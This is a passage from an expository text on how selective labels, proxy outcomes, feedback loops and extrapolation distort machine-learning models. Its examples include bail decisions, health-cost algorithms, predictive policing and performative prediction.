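To tell these apart, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges at the same courthouse in the same month see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If the stricter judges had chosen these additional people by starting with the riskiest, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

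The researchers could then start with the people whom lenient judges had released and calculate what would have happened if the court had also jailed some of them. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because the data show what each of these people did after release, and a jailed defendant cannot miss court. The researchers used the model of outcomes to choose whom to jail, and separately used a second model trained to predict whether judges would jail someone. The table compares both models with the second most lenient fifth of judges.

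| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Extra jailing needed for 9.9% fewer missed court dates | Fall in missed court dates from 6.6 points more jailing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model of judges' decisions | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Model of outcomes | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

The model of decisions did better than the judges, as expected from the research on bootstrapping. Models that each copied a single judge also did better than the judges, so the gain did not come only from averaging many judges. But the model of outcomes did much better than the model of decisions. Both models had the same recorded features available, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of how much changing the label improves performance.

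It is harder to work out what would happen if a court released people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would miss court as often as released defendants with similar files. On that assumption, choosing whom to release by predicted risk could reduce missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by about 42% with no increase in missed dates. Both figures also assume that judges would always follow the model's advice.

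The same assumption misled the outcome model in the search example. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. If judges jail every young defendant who has one, and the data don't record tattoos, the young defendants they release will make all young defendants look safer than they are. The researchers therefore tested a worst case, assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court if released. The estimated reductions were still 58% of the original estimate for missed court dates and 44% for jailing.

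Judges may care about more than missed court dates. The model's choices would also have reduced rearrests, by 11% overall and 15% for violent crime. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of the people the model would jail, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. When the researchers stopped the model from jailing more of either group than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. Gains were somewhat smaller in a second dataset, of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban U.S. counties. There the model could have reduced missed court dates and rearrests by 18.8%, or the number of people in jail by 24.5%.

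How much reversal to expect in bail depends on how well judges use information missing from the data. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose overrides no better than random. If judges elsewhere are similar, their unrecorded information adds little, so any reversal would be small. The error from assuming that jailed defendants resemble released ones would also be small. Police officers watching someone in the street may have better information, so the result might not apply to searches.

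### Inconsistent decisions as accidental experiments

The New York comparison was possible only because judges disagree with one another. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues more generally that inconsistent decisions are valuable training data because they work like accidental experiments. If a recruiter who usually rejects a certain kind of candidate sometimes accepts one because of the weather or a good mood, the data will include some evidence of how such candidates perform, which it would lack if the recruiter rejected them every time.

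In Cowgill's model, a recruiter chooses which of two types of candidate will take a job test. Type 1 candidates pass with probability *p*₁ and type 0 candidates with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiter is biased towards type 0, but random influences sometimes change the choice, so the recruiter picks type 1 with probability *q*, which is at most one half. As in the police example, the label is compound. It is 1 if a candidate took the test and passed, and 0 otherwise. With enough data, the predictions of a model trained on these labels approach *q* · *p*₁ for type 1 and (1 − *q*) · *p*₀ for type 0. The company then always picks the type with the higher prediction.

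The model picks the better candidates if *q* · *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) · *p*₀, or equivalently if *q* > *p*₀/(*p*₀ + *p*₁). Suppose 60% of type 1 candidates would pass and 30% of type 0. The model then picks type 1 if the recruiter does so more than a third of the time. If the recruiter picks type 1 in 40% of cases, the predictions are 0.24 for type 1 and 0.18 for type 0, so the model always picks type 1. If the recruiter picks type 1 in 20% of cases, the predictions are 0.12 and 0.24, so the model always picks type 0. This is worse than the recruiter, who picks the better type in a fifth of cases. If the recruiter's choices have no randomness, the model copies them exactly.

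Correcting a bigger mistake takes less randomness. If 90% of type 1 candidates would pass and only 10% of type 0, the recruiter has to pick type 1 just over 10% of the time for the model to pick the right type. Even then, the model will usually understate the difference between the types. In the example where *q* is 40%, type 1 candidates are twice as likely to pass, but the model's prediction for them is only a third higher. The ratio is correct only if the recruiter picks at random.

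Cowgill draws two conclusions that go against common practice. Models correct the most bias where the old decisions were inconsistent, but they also fit the data worst there. A developer who looks for projects where models score well on test data will therefore tend to avoid the ones where a model would help most. Experts' decisions may also be worse training data than novices' if the experts are more consistent, even when their decisions are better on average.

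The threshold for *q* comes from the choice of label. In Cowgill's model, the random influences are unrelated to ability, so the candidates who take the test are a fair sample of their type. Given enough tests, a developer who used only their results would find pass rates of 60% and 30%, however rarely the recruiter picked type 1. In Rambachan and Roth's model, ignoring the people whom officers did not search causes the error, because officers chose whom to search using information that predicts the outcome. A developer therefore needs to know why people with the same file got different decisions. The recorded outcomes are more trustworthy if the decisions differed because of moods than if they differed because of private information.

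The inconsistency also has to occur in every kind of case, because standard corrections for selection assume that each kind of person had some chance of having their outcome observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is often untrue of expert decisions. For example, some conditions may make a defendant ineligible for bail. An organisation can create the missing variation by randomising some decisions. Replacing people with a model removes variation, because the model decides identical cases the same way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining the model only on the cases it accepted can make its errors worse.

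### Estimating a model's error when outcomes are missing

Selective labels distort the evaluation of a model as well as its training. A hospital that evaluates a model on patients with known outcomes learns how well it works for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test. If the hospital then shares the model with another hospital, differences between their patients (covariate shift) add to the problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's error in the new hospital before anyone uses it there. The method requires outcomes for some of the first hospital's patients but only recorded features for the second's.

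The method starts by giving each patient with a known outcome a weight. If *L* is the model's error on a patient with features *X*, the average error in the new hospital is the average over the first hospital's patients of

[*p*_new(*X*) / *p*_old(*X*)] × [*D* / π(*X*)] × *L*.

The first ratio is how common such patients are in the new hospital relative to the old one. *D* is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it is missing, and π(*X*) is the probability that doctors order the test for such a patient.

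Suppose 80% of the first hospital's patients are younger and 20% are older, while the second hospital has equal numbers of each. Doctors at the first hospital test half of the younger patients and a tenth of the older ones. The model's average error is 0.1 on younger patients and 0.3 on older ones. Out of 1,000 patients at the first hospital, 400 younger and 20 older ones have known outcomes, and the average error among them is 0.11. The average error across all patients at the second hospital will be 0.20. The formula gives each younger patient a weight of (0.5/0.8) × (1/0.5) = 1.25 and each older patient a weight of (0.5/0.2) × (1/0.1) = 25, which produces the correct estimate of 0.20. But three quarters of that total comes from just 20 patients, so a few unusual ones could make the estimate inaccurate.

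Ulichney and Coston reduce this problem with a second model, which predicts the first model's error for each kind of patient. They average these predictions over the new hospital's patients and use the weights only to correct the second model's mistakes. They tested the method on intensive care records from a database of over 200,000 admissions to US hospitals, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. Their method had less bias than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems in all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the training hospital. Its total error, which includes random variation, was among the lowest, though for one hospital the results were too uncertain to show which method was best.

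They also applied it to real laboratory results, where the true error is unknown because nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the error estimates that ignored covariate shift were well below the new method's at two of the hospitals. An administrator relying on the lower estimates could have adopted a model that was less accurate than it seemed.

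The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, whether a doctor orders a test is unrelated to what it would show. It also assumes no concept shift between the hospitals. The data cannot directly confirm either assumption. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both the ordering of tests and the results, every method they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger. For example, if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill, and nobody records how the patient looks, reweighting cannot correct the resulting bias.

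In such cases, the developer may have to give a range instead of a single rate. In the search example with unbiased officers, the police search 20% of the group and find contraband on 60% of them. Anywhere from none to all of the other 80% could be guilty, so the rate for the whole group is between 0.12 and 0.92. If the developer assumes that officers correctly judged everyone they did not search to be below 0.3, the top of the range falls to 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. The compound label gives 0.12, the bottom of the range, because it treats everyone who was not searched as innocent. The outcome model gives 0.60, which is above the narrower range.

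Several papers take this approach or look for ways to fill the gap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) compares algorithms with human decision-makers and gives only partial answers when the person had information missing from the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges for the losses in the worst cases and works out where collecting more outcomes would narrow a range most for the money. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone observes a recovery. For patients with no observed outcome, it tests models against experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are hypothetical data, and a model that agrees with them may only be repeating the experts' mistakes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy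 in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in outcomes for jailed defendants rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

An outcome can be the wrong thing to predict even when it is available for everyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that health systems used to select patients with complex needs for additional help. The program's risk score was a prediction of how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems spend less on Black patients, who have less access to care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving additional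 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has trouble getting appointments, so her care costs $6,000 a year while the other's costs $10,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank her as less in need of help, and more data or a better algorithm would not change this. Cost is partly a record of past decisions about whom to treat, even though it looks like a neutral outcome, so a model that predicts it repeats those decisions.

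According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

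A professional's judgment can also be a poor label for what a patient experiences. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) studied knee arthritis in 4,172 people, with 36,369 observations of individual knees. Black patients had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall. Radiologists' severity grades explained little of this difference, which might suggest that its causes, such as stress, lay outside the knee. The researchers trained a model to predict the patient's reported pain from the X-ray, rather than the radiologist's grade.

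According to slides published by the National Academies, adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the pain gap between Black patients and others by 9%, while adjusting for the model's predictions reduced it by 43%. The model's predictions also explained about twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups. Among patients with severe pain, using the model's scores to decide who was eligible for surgery would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified.

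According to the slides, if a model can predict pain from a picture of the knee, the pain must be in the knee. This is persuasive unless the X-ray also contains clues to traits such as the patient's race or income, which a model could use to predict pain that had other causes. But the question could not have come up with a model trained on the radiologists' grades, because it would have learned to miss whatever they missed.

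In both medical studies, the better label was closer to the facts about the patient. In other cases, the organisation wants the human judgment itself, and a more factual label makes the model worse. A school that wants to automate its dress code could ask people whether an outfit breaks the code. Or it could ask them whether the outfit has certain features, such as a short skirt, and have a computer apply the rule. One would expect both methods to give the same answer.

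*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts for each rule, and 20 people judged every item under each of two conditions. In one, people who didn't know the rule said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the three. In the other, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

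More items counted as violations under all four rules when people judged only the facts. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. Telling people what the features would be used to decide, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, did not remove the difference.

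Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's judgments about violations, and they wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell as much as it would from adding noise to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For online comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small one on those judgments instead of the factual labels improved it by 5.5%.

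Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong judgment could harm someone, whereas a mistake about the length of a skirt would not. The participants were paid online workers judging invented cases, so a teacher facing a real pupil might be more or less lenient. The researchers leave open which procedure is better. A school might prefer to have a computer apply the rule to the facts if it decides that its staff are too forgiving, or that they forgive some pupils more than others.

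If the school wants its staff's judgment without their biases, it can't get it from old decisions or factual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, though they acknowledge that this costs much more than training on past decisions.

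## When a model's decisions become its next training data

New judgments cost money, so an organisation that updates its model usually retrains it on the records its own work produces. Once the model is in use, its decisions help determine what those records contain. A lender's model approves some applicants, the lender learns whether they repay, and the next version of the model is trained on those results. As in the bail and search examples, outcomes are known only for the selected cases, but here the model does the selecting. This creates a feedback loop in which a mistake in one version can distort the training data for the next.

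The best-studied example is predictive policing. A police department trains a model on the times and places of recorded crimes and sends patrols wherever the model predicts the most crime. The officers record offences that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the department adds these to the training data.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this in Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of such software. The algorithm divides a city into squares and predicts the crime rate in square *n* at time *t* as

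λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where the sum runs over the earlier crimes recorded in that square, at times *tᵢ*. The background rate μₙ is fixed for each square. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Seismologists developed this kind of formula to predict aftershocks. PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

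In Oakland's police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac applied a national health survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, and they describe the result as "predicting future policing, not future crime". The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

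This first result involves no loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. The researchers then assumed that patrols would find more crime, so they raised the number of crimes observed in targeted squares by 20% and fed the extra crimes into the following days' predictions. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the squares it was already targeting.

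Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live, which matters for the first result. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, the researchers reply that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. They also point out that the loop does not depend on their estimates of drug use, because the extra records would distort even a perfectly representative dataset.

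The loop depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers chose. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites evidence that the real figure varies greatly with the offence. After New York's police changed their strategy, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. But across 26 large American cities, having 10% more officers per resident was associated with only a 1.54% higher rate of reporting household thefts to the police. Recorded crime seems to depend heavily on police activity when officers have to look for the offence, and much less when victims report it.

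### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to show how the loop can escalate. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a ball for every recorded crime, in one colour for A and another for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. The chance of patrolling a district is therefore proportional to its recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that a patrol finds crime at the district's true rate, which is a favourable assumption for the software.

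Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the districts have equal crime rates. Only recorded crimes change the urn, so we can ignore days without one. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the next recorded crime is in A with probability 2/3. The chance that both are in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. After three recorded crimes, the number in A is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. After *n* recorded crimes, each number from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1).

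The long-run share of patrols in A is therefore equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In half of such cities, one district would end up with more than three quarters of the patrols, despite having no more crime than the other. Early luck decides the split, and later data cannot correct it because a 90:10 split of patrols produces a 90:10 split of new records.

The longer the starting record, the less the long-run share depends on chance. That share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the archive begins with 600 crimes in A and 400 in B, only because the police used to patrol A more, A's share will almost certainly settle between 55% and 65%. So when crime rates are equal, the loop preserves the old disparity indefinitely but doesn't tend to widen it.

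Now suppose the crime rates differ, so that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn holds equal numbers of A and B balls, B supplies 0.11/0.21 = 52.4% of the new ones. That would be the right share of patrols for B if patrols should be proportional to crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the patrols and so supplies 54.8% of the new balls. B's share keeps climbing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%.

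Reaching that point may take a very long time. In this example, the number of A balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of B balls. Starting from 1,000 of each, B would need about two million recorded crimes before it received twice as many patrols as A. The process is faster if the crime rates differ more or the model discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland regions with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The busier region should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

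Crimes reported by residents enter the data no matter where police patrol, so they weaken the loop. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if residents' reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as officers' discoveries, B's share settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The more alarming result therefore applies mainly to offences that the police discover themselves. However, if people in one district are less willing to call the police, the model will underestimate crime there even without a loop.

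### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the model's training data. The more likely the model was to send a patrol to a district, the larger the share of that district's discoveries the department leaves out. In the urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new ball for that crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's.

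Suppose 90% of patrols go to B, and the crime rates are again 10% in A and 11% in B. In 1,000 days, the officer finds 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. Dropping 90% of B's records and 10% of A's leaves, on average, 9.9 in B and 9 in A, which is the correct ratio of 11 to 10. The method works for the same reason as weighting hospital patients by how rarely doctors test people like them, but here it discards more than four fifths of the data. When the researchers applied it to PredPol's algorithm in simulation, the predictions remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares instead of drifting away from them.

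The department has to know the probability of each patrol. As with other corrections for selection, the method fails if some districts have no chance of a patrol, such as when the department always patrols the squares with the highest predictions. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one district, the extra arrests will still look like extra crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if this assumption is false.

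### Stable models and good models

In the urn, the model changes which crimes the police record, but not how many occur. Predictions can also change what people do. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they predict. In their framework, using a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of cases and outcomes, D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution.

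A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data it would produce.

One of their examples, recast here as lending, shows the difference. Half of a bank's borrowers look risky. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky-looking borrowers would default, and 30% of the others would. When the bank raises its prediction for the risky-looking group, it charges them more, and their default rate rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point added to the prediction. For the other borrowers, the default rate falls by 0.2 points for each point the bank takes off its prediction.

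| Model | Predicted default rate, risky-looking borrowers | Actual rate once the bank uses the model | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The bank first predicts 70% and observes 74%. It retrains to predict 74%, observes 74.8%, and approaches 75% with further retraining. At 75%, its predictions match its data exactly, and nothing in the data shows that the bank's own interest rates caused some of the defaults. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*.

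The optimal model exaggerates the risk, because higher interest rates make outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict. It is optimal only in the sense that its errors are small, and borrowers who look risky are worse off under it than under either of the other models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the current data better, from steering, or moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

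Retraining does not always settle on a stable prediction. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a clear road, drivers fill it, and if it predicts a jam, they stay away. Retraining on the latest data will reverse the prediction every time. In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction will come true after it is published. Neither of the app's predictions comes true, because drivers switch abruptly between filling the road and avoiding it.

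Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount γ as the parameters change.
- The slope of the loss changes smoothly, by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. They shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters, and ε is less than γ/β.

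Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the distance shrinks by a factor of five each time, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks generally do not have a strongly convex loss, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms that update continually also reach stability if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

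*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, the model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the data always take the value *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*. The performative risk is therefore −0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 1 or −1 and highest at 0. A developer who starts at 1 and keeps retraining gets 0.75, then 0.5625, and so on towards the stable model at 0. Each new model has a lower loss than the previous one on the data just collected, but once in use its loss is higher than the previous model's was. The loss function is artificial, but the example meets all three conditions for convergence, so those conditions do not guarantee a good model.

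Models that generate text or images can enter a similar loop when their output ends up in later training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining converges here too if the generated share of the data is small enough.

### When only accepted cases have outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the developer sees everyone's outcome after each round. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* drops this assumption and finds that convergence to the stable model is no longer guaranteed.

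In its main example, nobody's behaviour changes. Every applicant for a loan would repay, but 90% have a feature *x* = −1 and 10% have *x* = 1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)), where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum, and the lender accepts anyone with a probability of at least 50%. If the lender saw all the outcomes, retraining would give θ = 0, because a higher θ improves predictions for the minority but worsens them for the majority. But if θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the minority. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model now gives the rejected majority a 5% chance of repaying.

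This model is unusually crude. A model with one more parameter could represent everyone repaying, but the accepted cases alone still wouldn't show that the rejected applicants were good risks. The example proves that the error can be as large as the range of models allows, but it doesn't prove that errors are usually that large.

To fix this, the researchers keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume a range of possible repayment rates for them. For example, if accepted applicants near the cutoff repay 70% of the time, and the rate for a group of rejected applicants can differ from that by at most 10 points, the group's rate must be between 60% and 80%. The model is then trained on the actual outcomes for accepted applicants and approximately the worst case within the range for rejected ones. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one, but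 not that retraining converges.

The method was tested in a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 observations each, where the model's decisions changed people's credit scores. The method ended closer to the stable model than the other methods that lacked the rejected applicants' outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds the way an existing method does gave almost the same results as training only on the latest accepted applicants.

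The method requires a limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, and the main experiments assume that the lender knows this limit. A lender that uses a strict cutoff cannot estimate it from the accepted cases, so in a further experiment the researchers estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random.

### Evidence from police departments

Field trials of predictive policing have mostly measured its immediate effects. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas. A random draw determined whether a human analyst or an algorithm like the one in the Oakland simulation had chosen the areas.

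The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when analysts did. Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower. This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased, but it does not show whether arrests were biased under both. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that an earlier paper on the trials, which Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote, had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

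The trial provides little evidence about the loop. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, for which the urn model predicts a weaker effect than for drug arrests. The algorithm and the analysts also took turns in the same divisions, so any gradual distortion of the records could have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse for a system trained on arrests or on offences that leave officers more discretion.

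Patrols also prevent crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a 12-month experiment in Pittsburgh. Predicted hot spots that received extra patrols had 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes than comparable hot spots without them, a difference of 24 crimes. The researchers found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities, but they stress that this depended on officers engaging with residents rather than enforcing the law aggressively.

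Patrols can also reverse the loop by preventing crime. Suppose 100 crimes would occur in an area without extra patrols, and residents would report 40 of them. If patrols prevent a quarter of the crimes, 75 remain and residents report 30. Recorded crime will rise only if officers discover more than 10 of the other 45, which they might easily do for drug offences but probably not for burglaries. If they discover fewer than 10, the area will look safer in the data and the model will send fewer patrols there. The Pittsburgh experiment could not show which effect is larger over time, because no place received extra patrols two weeks in a row.

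Policing can produce the same loop without a sophisticated model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. They simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore crime records, assuming in some settings that residents reported 40% of crimes. Both approaches increasingly concentrated patrols. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and its patrols had the smallest racial gap in five.

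Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last. However, on one of their measures of racial bias, the hot-spot method that used only the past month's data worsened fastest in five of the eight settings. In some settings the feedback loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records. A department that stops using the software may still have the loop.

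To detect the loop in a real department, researchers would need several years of one system's predictions, records of where officers went, and a measure of crime that did not depend on the police. The Markup (2021) reports that few independent studies of predictive policing software exist because the companies have not released their raw data. Even the Oakland study used the published algorithm rather than predictions that a police department had received.

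## What a model does in situations its data do not contain

No archive covers every case a model will be given, and the training loss is computed only on the recorded cases. If a developer changed a model's answers only for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data, the training loss would stay the same, and so would the score on held-out cases from the same source. The model's answers to such inputs therefore depend on the form of the model and the details of its training.

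*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a model that copies an expert's recorded actions and then has to work in a new environment. If the expert would meet entirely different situations there, even an infinite record from the old environment cannot determine what the expert would do. For example, a driving model trained only on dry, sunny roads might attempt a normal turn in a blizzard and crash. Many policies match the expert on every sunny road but differ on ice, and the record can't rule any of them out.

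### One archive and four answers

Suppose an archive records a threat score from 0 to 10 and the strength of the government's response for each past crisis. The response rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0 to 5 at a score of 10. An analyst then asks for a prediction of the response to a crisis with a score of 30.

For a score of 30, a straight line fitted to these cases predicts 15, because the response was always half the score. A nearest-neighbour rule copies the response to the most similar past case, so it gives 5. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the score is above 9, and gives every case in a group the group's average response. A score of 30 is in the same group as a score of 9.5, so the tree predicts a little under 5. If the archive has as many low scores as high ones, a model that falls back on the average for unfamiliar cases predicts 2.5, a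 weaker response than it would predict for a score of 8.

All four models can fit the archive closely, so a test on held-out cases would barely distinguish them. The best answer depends on facts the archive lacks. If a response of 5 already means full mobilisation, 15 has no meaning. If a strong response to such a serious threat would start a war, the best answer might be lower than any the four models give.

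### Neural networks and straight lines

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The common ReLU activation leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network therefore consists of straight pieces joined at corners. Training places the corners where the data bend, so beyond the data the last piece continues in a straight line.

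Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on curved functions. The predictions straightened almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to them explained more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that, for extremely wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps, the slope of the predictions in any direction away from the origin settles to a constant. Networks of other depths and widths behaved the same way in their experiments.

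A straight continuation is correct if the true relationship is linear, but the network learns the right line only if the training data vary in every direction. When one feature had the same value throughout training, the networks made much larger errors even on linear functions. An archive of crises that all involved the same adversary has this flaw, so it holds no information about how the response should change with the adversary, however many crises it contains.

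The activation function also affects what a network does outside its training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with three different activations on *y* = *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. All three fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond it, the ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had reached at the edge, which gives about 27 at *x* = 6 instead of 36. The network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is a standard choice in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Its output grew almost linearly on both sides and was about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

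Networks can also extrapolate correctly. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on |*x*| continues it with almost no error, since |*x*| consists of two straight pieces and the training range includes the corner between them. A zigzag with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of the teeth will miss the other 47. To extrapolate correctly, a model must be able to express the true rule, and its data must cover every bend in that rule. Nobody can confirm from an archive of past decisions alone that both conditions hold.

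A classifier that extends a straight line beyond its data can give nearly certain predictions there. Suppose a model converts a threat score *x* into a probability of retaliation by computing *s* = *x* − 5 and applying the formula from the Texas admissions model, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). At a score of 10, the probability is 99.3%. At a score of 30, the predicted chance of no retaliation is about one in 72 billion, although the archive has no case above 10. Rocha and colleagues cite a result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their data.

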